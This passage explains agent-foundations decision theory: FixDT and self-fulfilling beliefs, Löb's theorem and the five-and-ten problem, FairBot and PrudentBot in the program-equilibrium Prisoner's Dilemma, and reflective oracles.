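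Demski says that all the fixed points satisfy both pieces of information, whatever the weights. This holds if the distribution gives some probability to both "open with the lights on" and "closed and dark", but otherwise there can be fixed points that don't satisfy both. With equal weights, one of these has the shop open in the dark with a probability of 10% and closed and dark the rest of the time. The first belief raises the 10% to 20% and the second lowers it to 0, so this distribution is not a fixed point of either belief, but it is a fixed point of the mixture because the average is 10% again.

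### Actions as self-fulfilling beliefs

So far, the agent chooses a distribution and would then have to choose an action in the usual way. FixDT can merge these two decisions by letting the agent's beliefs control its body. If a robot's motor runs whenever the robot is confident enough that the motor will run, the beliefs "the motor will run" and "the motor won't run" are both self-fulfilling, and the robot decides what to do by choosing between them.

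The model then needs no separate category of actions, because an action is a part of the world that responds usefully to the agent's probabilities. In Demski's comparison, a writer's fingers type what the writer expects them to type, just as troops go where their general expects them to go. Observations can be treated similarly. A belief that depends on a thermometer's reading, and has enough weight to override the others, makes the agent's probabilities match that reading.

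Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem believes that its probability of taking one box is self-fulfilling and that the predictor is 99% accurate. Every probability q of one-boxing is then a fixed point, with an expected value of $990,000 × q + $11,000 × (1 − q), so the agent chooses q = 1. It reaches the same answer as evidential decision theory because each fixed point includes the correlation between its choice and the prediction. Similarly, two FixDT agents can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each believes that the other's probability of cooperating matches its own. Demski doesn't think this improves much on evidential decision theory, because nobody has shown that agents would learn these beliefs about each other.

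### Learning to use a motor

A robot that has to be told which parts of the world it controls still has a list of actions in all but name. Ideally it would find out for itself. Suppose that when the robot's probability that its motor will run is p, the motor actually runs with a probability of

b(p) = 3p² − 2p³

This correct map has fixed points at 0, ½ and 1. It raises values between ½ and 1 and lowers values between 0 and ½, so 0 and 1 are attracting and ½ is repelling. For example, applying it repeatedly from 0.6 gives 0.648, then about 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97.

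Now suppose the robot is unsure how the motor works and gives equal weight to the correct map and a false one, p/2, which halves the probability.

| Robot's probability p | Correct map | False map | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.125 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 0.844 | 0.375 | 0.609 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The average is below p everywhere except at 0, so 0 is now the only fixed point. Even if the robot badly wants the motor to run, it has to settle on a probability of 0, and the motor stays off. This outcome was certain under both maps, so observing it gives the robot no reason to shift weight from one to the other. Including the false map in the average has removed the option that would have shown it to be false, and the same thing will happen tomorrow.

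The outcome depends on the false map's starting weight. If it is above 20%, the only fixed point is 0. If it is 10%, there is still a high fixed point at about 0.94, and a robot that wants the motor to run will choose it. The correct map then gives the motor a 99% chance of running, and the false map gives it a 47% chance. If the weights change by Bayes's rule, each run of the motor halves the false map's weight, and the fixed point moves towards 1. But there is about a 1% chance that the motor stays off on the first try, which would raise the false map's weight to about 84% and leave the robot stuck at 0.

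Demski compares the problem to a weakness of "futarchy", a system for making decisions with prediction markets. Traders bet on how well each option would turn out, and the organizers cancel bets on options they don't choose. A rich trader who dislikes an option can bet heavily that it would be a disaster. The organizers then reject the option and return the trader's money, so the prediction is never tested. Demski thinks Caspar Oesterheld's work on decision markets may be the best remedy, but has no specific proposal for combining it with FixDT.

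### Attracting and repelling fixed points

The robot only sees whether the motor runs, and it can only adopt probabilities that its present beliefs confirm. It therefore can't try out different probabilities and see what b returns for each, which would make the correct map easy to learn. It can only reward beliefs that pushed its probability towards what then happened.

This method works better for attracting fixed points than for repelling ones. If the robot's probability is 0.9, the motor runs with a probability of 0.972. Beliefs that pushed the probability up towards 1 are right on average and gain weight, which moves the robot's probability closer to 1. If the robot's probability is 0.55, the motor runs with a probability of about 0.575. A belief that pulled the probability down towards ½ moved it in the wrong direction, so it loses weight, even though ½ is a fixed point.

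The argument applies to beliefs that aim at a particular point. A belief that contains the whole correct map predicts 0.575 and does well, so a robot that gives this map enough weight can still learn about the repelling point. Demski offers the argument as a reason for pessimism, not a proof that FixDT can't work. If the argument is right, the consequences could be serious, because the attracting fixed points may be terrible and the repelling ones wonderful.

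In a reply to *FixDT*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, asks what is wrong with settling for the attracting ones. In Kosoy's example, an agent watches two switches, A and B. It knows that it controls one of them and that the other behaves like a fair coin, but not which is which. When its probability that the controlled switch will be up is x, the switch is up with a probability of

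f(x) = ½ + ½ ∛(2x − 1)

This function also has attracting points at 0 and 1 and a repelling one at ½.

A single round shows how the agent learns. At first it gives equal weight to controlling A and controlling B. Its fixed points for "A will be up" are then about 0.32, 0.5 and 0.68, and the same three apply to B. Suppose it wants both switches up and picks 0.68 for each. If it controls A, then A will be up about 85% of the time and B half the time. When it sees A up and B down, its weight on controlling A rises to 85%. The highest fixed point for A rises to 0.89, and the one for B falls to 0.53. After more observations, the agent controls A almost fully and treats B as a coin flip.

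If the cube root is replaced by a cube, ½ becomes attracting and 0 and 1 become repelling. The agent's only fixed point is then ½ for each switch as long as it is unsure which one it controls, so it has nothing to choose between and can't discover its control. Kosoy's example therefore supports Demski's distinction but suggests that it matters less than Demski fears. An agent that can reliably learn to move its own arm has learned most of what the theory needs. But the example assumes that the agent already has the correct hypothesis and gives it half the weight, and the robot with the motor got stuck under the same conditions. Kosoy's agent escapes because the switch is just a coin under its false hypothesis, which doesn't pull the probability towards a bad fixed point.

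### Exploring

The robot could gather evidence for the correct map by experimenting, but it would have to adopt a probability that it believed to be wrong. If it adopted a probability of 1 for five trials, the motor would run every time. The correct map predicts this with certainty and the false map gives each run a probability of ½, so the odds in favor of the correct map would rise from even to 32 to 1. But the robot's combined beliefs return 0.75 when it adopts a probability of 1. Demski objects that an agent that explores without breaking the epistemic constraint can never confirm a fixed point it doesn't already believe in.

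The robot might still find a repelling point indirectly, by learning what happens on either side of it. If probabilities of 0.6 are pushed up and probabilities of 0.4 are pushed down, continuity guarantees a fixed point in between. Demski doubts that the robot could stay there. A belief that aims at roughly the right attracting point gains weight, but one that holds the robot exactly on a repelling point gains nothing on average and eventually loses its influence through bad luck.

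The other reply is that every learning agent leaves some things untried. Nobody knows for certain that an elaborate ritual under a full moon wouldn't bring about utopia, and we don't consider a decision theory defective because it never recommends finding out. Demski accepts the comparison, but it seems less convincing for the motor, because moving its own body is among the first things an agent would need to learn.

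The learning problem is still open. *What comes with cheap math?* (2026) acknowledges that Demski's later project on trust between logical inductors (idealized reasoners that set probabilities through a market) leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies.

### Two repairs from active inference

Active inference is a theory in neuroscience in which the brain moves the body by predicting the movement. FixDT shares this idea, but in active inference the predictions are also biased towards success. Demski considers two ways of adding such a bias to FixDT.

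One way is to build it into the motor. If the motor copies the robot's probability, every probability is a fixed point and none is attracting. Suppose instead that running is the better outcome, and that when the robot's probability of running is p, the motor runs with probability 0.8p + 0.2. Starting from 0.5, the probability moves to 0.6, then 0.68, and so on towards 1, which is now the only fixed point and is attracting. The robot can no longer keep the motor off, but it prefers the motor to run anyway.

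Demski objects that the motor now needs a way to distinguish better outcomes from worse ones, which in a realistic problem would depend on everything else the robot believes. A stronger bias makes more good outcomes learnable, but it also shifts more of the decision to the motor. At the extreme, the motor would use the robot's beliefs to choose the best action by itself, which is ordinary decision theory carried out in the motor.

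The other way is to bias the agent's own probabilities. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. Each week there are 5% more runs than the network forecast. If it forecasts 100, there are 105. It honestly raises its next forecast to 105, and there are about 110. A forecast of no bank runs would have been correct, but that fixed point is repelling, meaning that honest corrections lead away from it.

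The network's executives therefore tell reporters to publish 10% less than their honest estimate. After the week with 105 runs, the reporters publish 94.5 and about 99 runs happen. The next week they publish 89.3 and about 94 happen, so the number of runs now falls.

Demski objects that the published figures are no longer forecasts in the usual sense, because the network doesn't expect them to be accurate, and that there is little point in using probabilities if they needn't be calibrated. Demski also objects that viewers may notice the policy and correct for it. If they read 94.5 as 105, they will react as they would to an honest forecast, and the number of runs will rise again. An agent that biases its probabilities therefore has to know whether the world responds to the figures themselves or to the honest estimates behind them. Demski concludes that the method will work in some cases but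 not in many of the interesting ones.

*Agents as Webs of Beliefs* (2026), an essay that builds on FixDT, makes a related distinction between cooperative and uncooperative parts of the world. The belief "my arm will move" is stable if a nerve responds to it by moving the arm, but unstable if someone reads the belief and holds the arm down. The essay suggests that a decision problem might count as fair if the world cooperates as the nerve does.

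### Where the utility function comes from

FixDT explains how an agent's preferences can determine its beliefs, but it takes the preferences as given. The agent uses its utility function to compare fixed points without asking whether it would want to keep that function.

This matters when a belief also changes what the agent wants. Suppose someone like Pettigrew's prospective parent will adopt a child if and only if she expects to. She can use her present utility function to choose between the two futures, but the only reason to use that function is that she has it now. Both futures might be recursively optimal in Pivato's sense.

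*Agents as Webs of Beliefs* tries to avoid a separate utility function by treating goals as beliefs. Its example is a runner who has a 36% chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4% chance if she doesn't. She thinks she has a 25% chance of training, which gives her a 12% chance of winning. Active inference would represent her goal by fixing her credence in winning at a higher level, say 28%. To make her beliefs consistent, she must then raise her probability of training to 75%, and because that probability is self-fulfilling, she becomes more likely to train.

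This moves her in the right direction, but someone who wants to win should train for certain. The 75% comes from the arbitrary choice of 28%. If she fixed her credence in winning at 50%, no amount of training could make her beliefs consistent, and she would have to deceive herself about something else.

The essay therefore replaces the fixed credence with a gentle upward pull, which it calls a drive. Evidence holds most of her beliefs in place, including the 36% and the 4%, but any probability of training would confirm itself, so even a very weak drive could raise that probability almost to 1. The essay defines a fully rational agent as the limit in which the drives become arbitrarily small compared with the evidence. Unlike a FixDT agent, such an agent wouldn't need to search through every fixed point, though it might get stuck at a poor one. The drives still come from outside the model,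 and the essay guesses that in people, evolution supplied them.

Roth applies a single principle to beliefs and desires, that one should have those it would be best to have. In one of his examples, a Buddhist monk's last remaining desire is to eat. If he lost it, he would reach Nirvana. But if he wanted to lose it and then did, he would starve and have to start again with many new desires. On Roth's view, he shouldn't want to lose the desire, because wanting to would be bad even though losing it would be good. Here a desire, like Bob's confidence, changes the facts by which we judge it. We can use Roth's principle to work out which desires the monk should have only if we already know which outcomes are best, and in FixDT the utility function has to supply the same information.

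FixDT allows the world to react to the agent's probabilities, but Demski points out that the world might also react to the map b from which the agent derived them. The agent would then need a map from maps to maps, and the world could react to that as well. *FixDT* lists this regress among the problems for future work.

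## Agents that prove theorems about their own choices

A FixDT agent can choose among beliefs that would become true if it adopted them. Something similar can happen with an agent that acts only on mathematical proofs. Although a proof's validity doesn't depend on who believes it, finding a proof that it will behave a certain way can cause the agent to behave that way.

Vladimir Slepnev described the standard example in 2011, as a model of updateless decision theory (which evaluates whole policies instead of single acts). The agent is a program A, and its world is a program U that runs A and returns a utility. A has the source code of both programs, including its own. It makes its choice in two steps:

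1. For each action a, it looks for a number u such that it can prove "if A takes action a, then U returns u".
2. It takes the action with the highest u.

The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. PA can describe programs because programs can be encoded as numbers. The search for a proof could run forever, so in the model A has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given sentence has a proof in PA.

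The "if … then" is the material conditional, written A = a → U = u. It is false only if A takes action a and U returns something other than u, so it is automatically true for every action that A doesn't take. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, points out that A could avoid this by working out what U would return for some other program that always takes action a. But then A could not use facts about itself, such as that a copy of it elsewhere will make the same choice.

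The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, supported much of the later work on such agents. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire explains why so many of the institute's papers cite a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

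### Löb's theorem

For any sentence φ, let □φ be the sentence of arithmetic that φ has a proof in PA. We assume that PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences. The sentence □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") is then always true, and one might expect PA to prove it for every φ. Löb showed that PA proves it only when PA also proves φ itself:

**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

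If φ is the sentence 0 = 1, then □φ → φ states that PA is consistent. PA doesn't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about □:

- **Necessitation.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ, because checking a proof is a finite calculation.
- **Distribution.** PA proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ), because a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ together give a proof of χ.
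- **Inner necessitation.** PA proves □φ → □□φ, which is necessitation carried out within PA.

It also needs a sentence ψ that refers to itself, which we can construct in much the same way as a quine. In words, ψ is "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA also proves each of these lines:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | construction of ψ |
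| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | line 1, necessitation |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | line 2, distribution |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | line 3, distribution |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | inner necessitation |
| 6 | □ψ → □φ | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → φ | line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ |
| 8 | ψ | lines 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □ψ | line 8, necessitation |
| 10 | φ | lines 7 and 9 |

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its utility is the number of dollars it gets. *Embedded Agency* shows how an agent that relies on proofs can end up with the $5. In a simplified version, the agent spends a long time looking for a proof of the following sentence, which we can call S:

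(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)

If it finds a proof, it takes the $5, because S seems to make the $10 worthless. Otherwise it takes the $10. We would expect it to find no proof, but Löb's theorem guarantees that there is one:

1. Suppose S has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10.
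3. So if S is provable, S is true. PA can follow this reasoning, which means that it proves □S → S.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5. Both conditionals are true, but the agent mistakenly reads "A = 10 → U = 0" as a claim about what it would get if it took the $10. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof and notes that the agent can't correct the mistake by thinking for longer. Similarly, the robot in the previous section never found out that it could run its motor. Unlike this agent, which believes only true sentences, the robot gave weight to a false hypothesis.

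This version is biased, because the agent looks only for an argument for taking the $5. Slepnev's agent accepts any proof about either bill, so the order of its search matters. If it looks at short proofs first, it takes the $10, because there is a short proof that taking the $10 yields $10. But in a more complicated world, that proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

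Checking that a proof is valid doesn't protect the agent either. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), by cousin_it (Slepnev's pseudonym), the agent receives a proof from another program and acts on it if it is valid. Vladimir Nesov comments that the other program is dangerous because it rejects natural arguments and accepts only spurious ones, and because the agent takes its results seriously. If the agent will act on a spurious argument once it has a proof, then the existence of a proof makes the argument's conclusion true, and Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

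*Embedded Agency* gives two reasons to doubt that a little uncertainty would help, even though no agent can be sure that its hardware will work. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. Second, uncertainty about hardware can itself produce bad conditionals. For example, an agent might always turn left for the poor reason that it believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably do other disastrous things too.

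### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov proposed a repair. The agent first checks, for each action, whether PA proves that the agent won't take it. If there is such a proof, the agent takes that action immediately. People call this rule "playing chicken with the universe".

The agent never has to carry out the threat. A proof that it won't take the $10 would make it take the $10, so PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, no such proof exists. This also rules out the spurious conditionals. PA proves A = 10 → U = 10 from the definition of U. If it also proved A = 10 → U = 0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, which it can't do.

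Benson-Tilsen asks whether a less drastic rule would be enough. The paper considers agents without Nesov's rule that have a list of possible utilities for each action. For each action a, such an agent asks the oracle about the utilities on the list in order and keeps the first u for which PA proves A = a → U = u. It then takes the action with the highest kept utility, breaking ties in favor of the later action. The agent knows the order of its own lists.

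For each action, the agent keeps either the true utility or the first entry on the list. If PA proves a wrong conditional about an action, it also proves the correct one, and the two together imply that the agent won't take the action. PA then proves every conditional about that action, so the oracle returns yes for the first entry.

Suppose there is a $5 bill on the left and a $10 bill on the right, and the left list starts with 5 and the right list with 0. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would keep 0 for the $10 bill and 5 for the $5 bill, so it would take the $5. A proof that the agent won't take the $10 would therefore ensure that it doesn't. By Löb's theorem, this proof exists, so the agent takes the $5. The table shows what happens with three pairs of lists and what happens if someone swaps the bills.

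| First entry, left | First entry, right | $5 on left, $10 on right | $10 on left, $5 on right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | takes $5 | takes $10 |
| 0 | 5 | takes $10 | takes $5 |
| 10 | 10 | takes $10 | takes $10 |

The first two agents succeed only if the bills happen to be in the right places. Benson-Tilsen concludes that an agent of this kind can be sure of the best result only if every list starts with the highest possible utility, or with a symbol for infinity. If a highest utility exists, though, the list for the action that wins ties can safely start with the second-highest, because only an action worth the maximum could then displace it.

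Starting every list with infinity amounts to playing chicken. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, the agent would value that action at infinity. It would then take an action that PA had proved it wouldn't take.

The rule has several drawbacks:

- **Self-knowledge.** The agent deliberately makes itself unpredictable. If PA proved that it takes the $10, PA would also prove that it doesn't take the $5, which the rule prevents. So neither the agent nor anyone else who relies on PA can prove what it will do.
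- **Computing power.** Only an oracle can establish that there is no proof of any length. A real program can only rule out proofs up to some limit.
- **Probabilities.** The obvious counterpart for an agent that reasons with probabilities is to take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal.
- **Self-approval.** It is not clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

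*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes random exploration as the probabilistic analogue of Nesov's rule. The agent occasionally takes each action at random, so it has some evidence about actions it would normally avoid. An agent following Nesov's rule never carries out its threat, whereas an agent that explores sometimes takes the $5.

### FairBot

Proofs that bring about their own conclusions can also be useful, for example in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma played by programs. Two players each submit a program, which reads the other program's source code and then cooperates (C) or defects (D). Each player gets 2 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its player gets 3 and the other gets 0.

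The simple program CliqueBot cooperates if and only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, but adding a comment to one of them makes both defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a solution in which each program has a small probability of acting without a simulation, so the chain of simulations eventually ends.

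*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. Because PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It therefore defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

FairBot cooperates when it plays against itself, although mutual defection also seems consistent. Let C be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code ensures that C ↔ □C and, in particular, PA proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves C, so both copies find a proof and cooperate.

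Two FairBots cooperate even if their programs differ. Let A be the sentence that the first FairBot cooperates and B the sentence that the second one does. Then PA proves □A → B and □B → A. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both programs cooperate. PA therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B), and by Löb's theorem it proves that both cooperate. The programs can be written in different programming languages and can even use different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms are strong enough to support this argument.

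An agent that plays chicken with the universe does badly here. PA can't prove that it will cooperate, so FairBot defects against it.

### Why there is exactly one solution

The equation C ↔ C is true whether C is true or false, but C ↔ □C has only one solution. Barasz and colleagues use a general theorem from provability logic, the study of the principles about □ that hold for systems like PA. By this theorem, if the unknown in an equation appears only under □, the equation has a solution, and PA proves that any two solutions are equivalent.

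We can see why by imagining levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. On each level, □φ is true if φ is true on every lower level. Level 0 has nothing below it, so every sentence of the form □φ is true there. To find C on level 3, we need only its values on levels 0, 1 and 2. The equation therefore determines C level by level, starting from level 0, much as the definition of the factorial starts from its first value. In C ↔ C, by contrast, the value of C on each level depends on itself.

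If a sentence is built only from □, a contradiction such as 0 = 1 and ordinary logical connectives, then PA proves it exactly when it is true on every level. The sentence itself is true exactly when it is true on every level from some point on.

| Equation | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C ↔ □C | true | true | true | C is true and provable |
| C ↔ □(0 = 1) | true | false | false | C is false |
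| G ↔ ¬□G | false | true | true | G is true but not provable |

The top row is FairBot against itself, and the middle row is FairBot against DefectBot. The bottom row is Gödel's sentence, "this sentence is not provable", which resembles the liar's sentence but has a solution because of the □. The equation x = x has more than one solution and x = 1 − x has none, but each has exactly one when the unknown on the right is put under □.

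The solution depends on which action requires a proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, consider a program called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If D is the sentence "CUPOD defects against CUPOD", then D ↔ □D, so by the same argument two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds more generous than FairBot.

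### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. FairBot would earn 3 instead of 2 by defecting, and Barasz and colleagues think it should. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that "chooses" not to make its host seriously ill, and we wouldn't repay the virus by infecting our friends.

Their PrudentBot cooperates only if two conditions hold:

1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
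2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, where PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass both tests. These are the payoffs to the program in each row:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
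| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The second test has to use the stronger system, PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires ruling out that PA is inconsistent and proves everything, which PA+1 can do but PA can't. This is why FairBot's defection holds only from level 1 upwards in the middle row of the previous table. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against FairBot and against itself.

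Checking how the opponent acts toward a third party such as DefectBot is also essential. A program that checks only how its opponent acts toward it cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot once PA proves that both cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues prove that any program of this type that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot.

PrudentBot does worse than CooperateBot against some opponents. One is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 2 against it and PrudentBot gets 1. No program is best against all others, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of another program's code. Barasz and colleagues suspect that programs like TrollBot would rarely arise naturally, but they have no formal definition of "best" that excludes such cases.

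### Proof searches of limited length

So far, FairBot has had unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies a version called FairBot_k that searches only proofs up to about k characters long. If k is very small, FairBot_k can't even prove that CooperateBot cooperates, so it defects.

If k is large, two copies of FairBot_k cooperate with each other, though it might seem that each would wait for the other until it ran out of proofs to check, and then defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

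The reason is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let □ₙφ be the sentence "φ has a proof of at most n characters", let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough.

**Parametric bounded Löb's theorem.** If the proof system proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

For FairBot_k, p(k) is "FairBot_k cooperates with itself" and f(k) is k. The proof follows the same steps as the table for Löb's theorem, while tracking the length of each proof. Writing k takes only about log k characters, so for large k the proofs about FairBot_k are very short compared with k.

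The main difficulty is inner necessitation, in line 5. Given a proof of length ℓ, the system must be able to prove that this proof exists, and the second proof will usually be longer. Let E(ℓ) be a bound on the second proof's length. The theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than E applied to any multiple of log k. Critch expected E to be roughly proportional to ℓ in practical systems, and Critch and colleagues assumed this.

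Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replaced the assumption with a theorem. For a specific proof system based on PA, they proved that E(ℓ) is at most a polynomial of degree 16, and they checked the proof with the program Lean. This bound is much weaker than a proportional one, but it is enough because the argument applies E only to proof lengths of at most some power of log k, and a polynomial in log k eventually falls below k.

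"Eventually" may mean a very large k. Ignoring constants, k doesn't overtake (log₂ k)¹⁶ for good until it reaches about 3 × 10³². The true threshold could be far lower, because the exponent 16 is only an upper bound. The time needed also depends on the order in which the programs try proofs. Critch and colleagues note that trying every string in alphabetical order takes exponential time, but that two programs which try the right proof first would cooperate in a fraction of a second.

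Critch also proves that two programs can cooperate without both being FairBots. Any two programs will cooperate if each does so whenever it can find a proof that the other will, provided that their limits are high enough and rise fast enough with the length of the opponent's code.

### Would a player replace FairBot?

No program can get more than 2 against FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots get 2 each, so neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. A player using FairBot against FairBot would therefore approve of keeping it, but would approve just as much of replacing it with PrudentBot. This makes FairBot reflectively consistent in this setting but not reflectively stable.

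Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. Neither answer can affect the other, so a causal decision theorist would advise each program to print D at the last moment and collect 3. But FairBot would not cooperate with a program that followed this advice. As in Newcomb's problem, the causal decision theorist would submit FairBot before the game and wish to defect once it began.

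These judgments all rely on the payoffs, but FairBot's code refers only to actions and proofs. Slepnev's agent compares utilities, but it takes them from U and has no way to evaluate them. In both models, the agent's actions refer to themselves, while its utility function is fixed and external. A spurious proof can therefore cost the agent $5 but can't change how much it values money.

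## Agents that predict themselves: reflective oracles

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so it would defect against an opponent that cooperates with 99% probability. An agent that maximizes expected utility needs to know how likely other agents are to take each action, even when those agents are trying to predict its actions too. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) describe an imaginary device that supplies these probabilities without contradiction.

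### Why programs can't all predict one another

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins a dollar if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time and access to each other's source code. If the second player predicts that the first will choose heads, it will choose tails. If the first predicts that, it will choose tails too. No pair of choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly. If each program runs the other to predict its choice, neither ever finishes.

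A program can call a predictor on itself and then output the opposite of the prediction, so for that program the predictor must either be wrong or never answer.

The same problem recurs with a more powerful predictor. An agent with a halting oracle, like the one Slepnev's agent used, can predict every ordinary program, but not every program that uses the oracle itself.

Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomize. In matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for each player to choose heads with probability ½. But game theory specifies the players in advance and treats them as a special kind of object. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that could treat other agents as ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds.

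### What a reflective oracle answers

Their machines are programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle. A question to the oracle consists of a machine M and a threshold p, and it means roughly "is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" M may consult the same oracle. The oracle is *reflective* if it follows these rules for every machine that is certain to stop and output 0 or 1:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers 1, for "yes".
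- If the probability is below p, it answers 0, for "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any probabilities.

A machine can use the oracle to estimate a probability to any desired precision. It queries the oracle with the threshold ½, then with ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to a range about 0.001 wide. But no number of queries can confirm an exact value, because the oracle may give either answer when the probability equals the threshold.

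This small gap removes the paradox. Suppose a contrary machine asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below ½, the machine would output 1 with probability above ½, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, making x equal to 1. If x were above ½, the oracle would always have to answer 0, making x equal to 0. The only consistent value is x = ½, so the oracle must answer 0 or 1 with equal probability.

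The same reasoning works for other machines that ask about themselves:

| Machine | Threshold | Possible values of x |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the opposite of the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Outputs the opposite of the answer | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Outputs the answer | 0.5 | 0, 0.5 or 1 |

The bottom row resembles "I will do whatever I expect to do". The rules allow three different oracles here, and the machine can't influence which one it has.

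### Why such an oracle exists

The oracle has to satisfy these rules for infinitely many machines at once, including machines that query it about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

Each point in the space is a pair of infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. One list, called *query*, gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question. The other, called *eval*, gives a supposed probability that each machine outputs 1. At the start, the lists need not agree with each other or with what the machines do.

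The set-valued map sends such a pair of lists to all the pairs that correct it by one step:

- **New query list.** For the question (M, p), the new entry is 1 if eval(M) is above p and 0 if it is below p. If eval(M) equals p, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
- **New eval list.** The new entry for M comes from running M for one step. If M stops, the entry is its output. If M tosses a coin, the entry is the weighted average of the old entries for the two machines that M might turn into. If M consults the oracle, the entry is the same kind of average, with weights from the old query list.

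Each new entry is therefore either a single number or can take any value from 0 to 1. The average of any two permitted pairs is also permitted, so the set is convex. As in the penalty kick, convexity depends on allowing random answers. The closed-graph condition also holds. If a sequence of eval entries converges to a number above p, the entries are eventually above p, so the new query entries are eventually 1.

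A fixed point is a pair of lists that needs no correction. Its eval list gives the true probability for every machine that is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, and its query list describes a reflective oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues give a more practical proof for a finite group of machines that query the oracle only about one another, and only a limited number of times. They turn each query, which is whether a machine outputs 1 with probability greater than p, into a player in a game. The player's payoff is the probability that the machine outputs 1 if the player chooses 1, and p if it chooses 0, so the better choice is also the correct answer. Extra players copy these choices so that machines can repeat a query. Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria will then find suitable answers.

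### A probability function that describes itself

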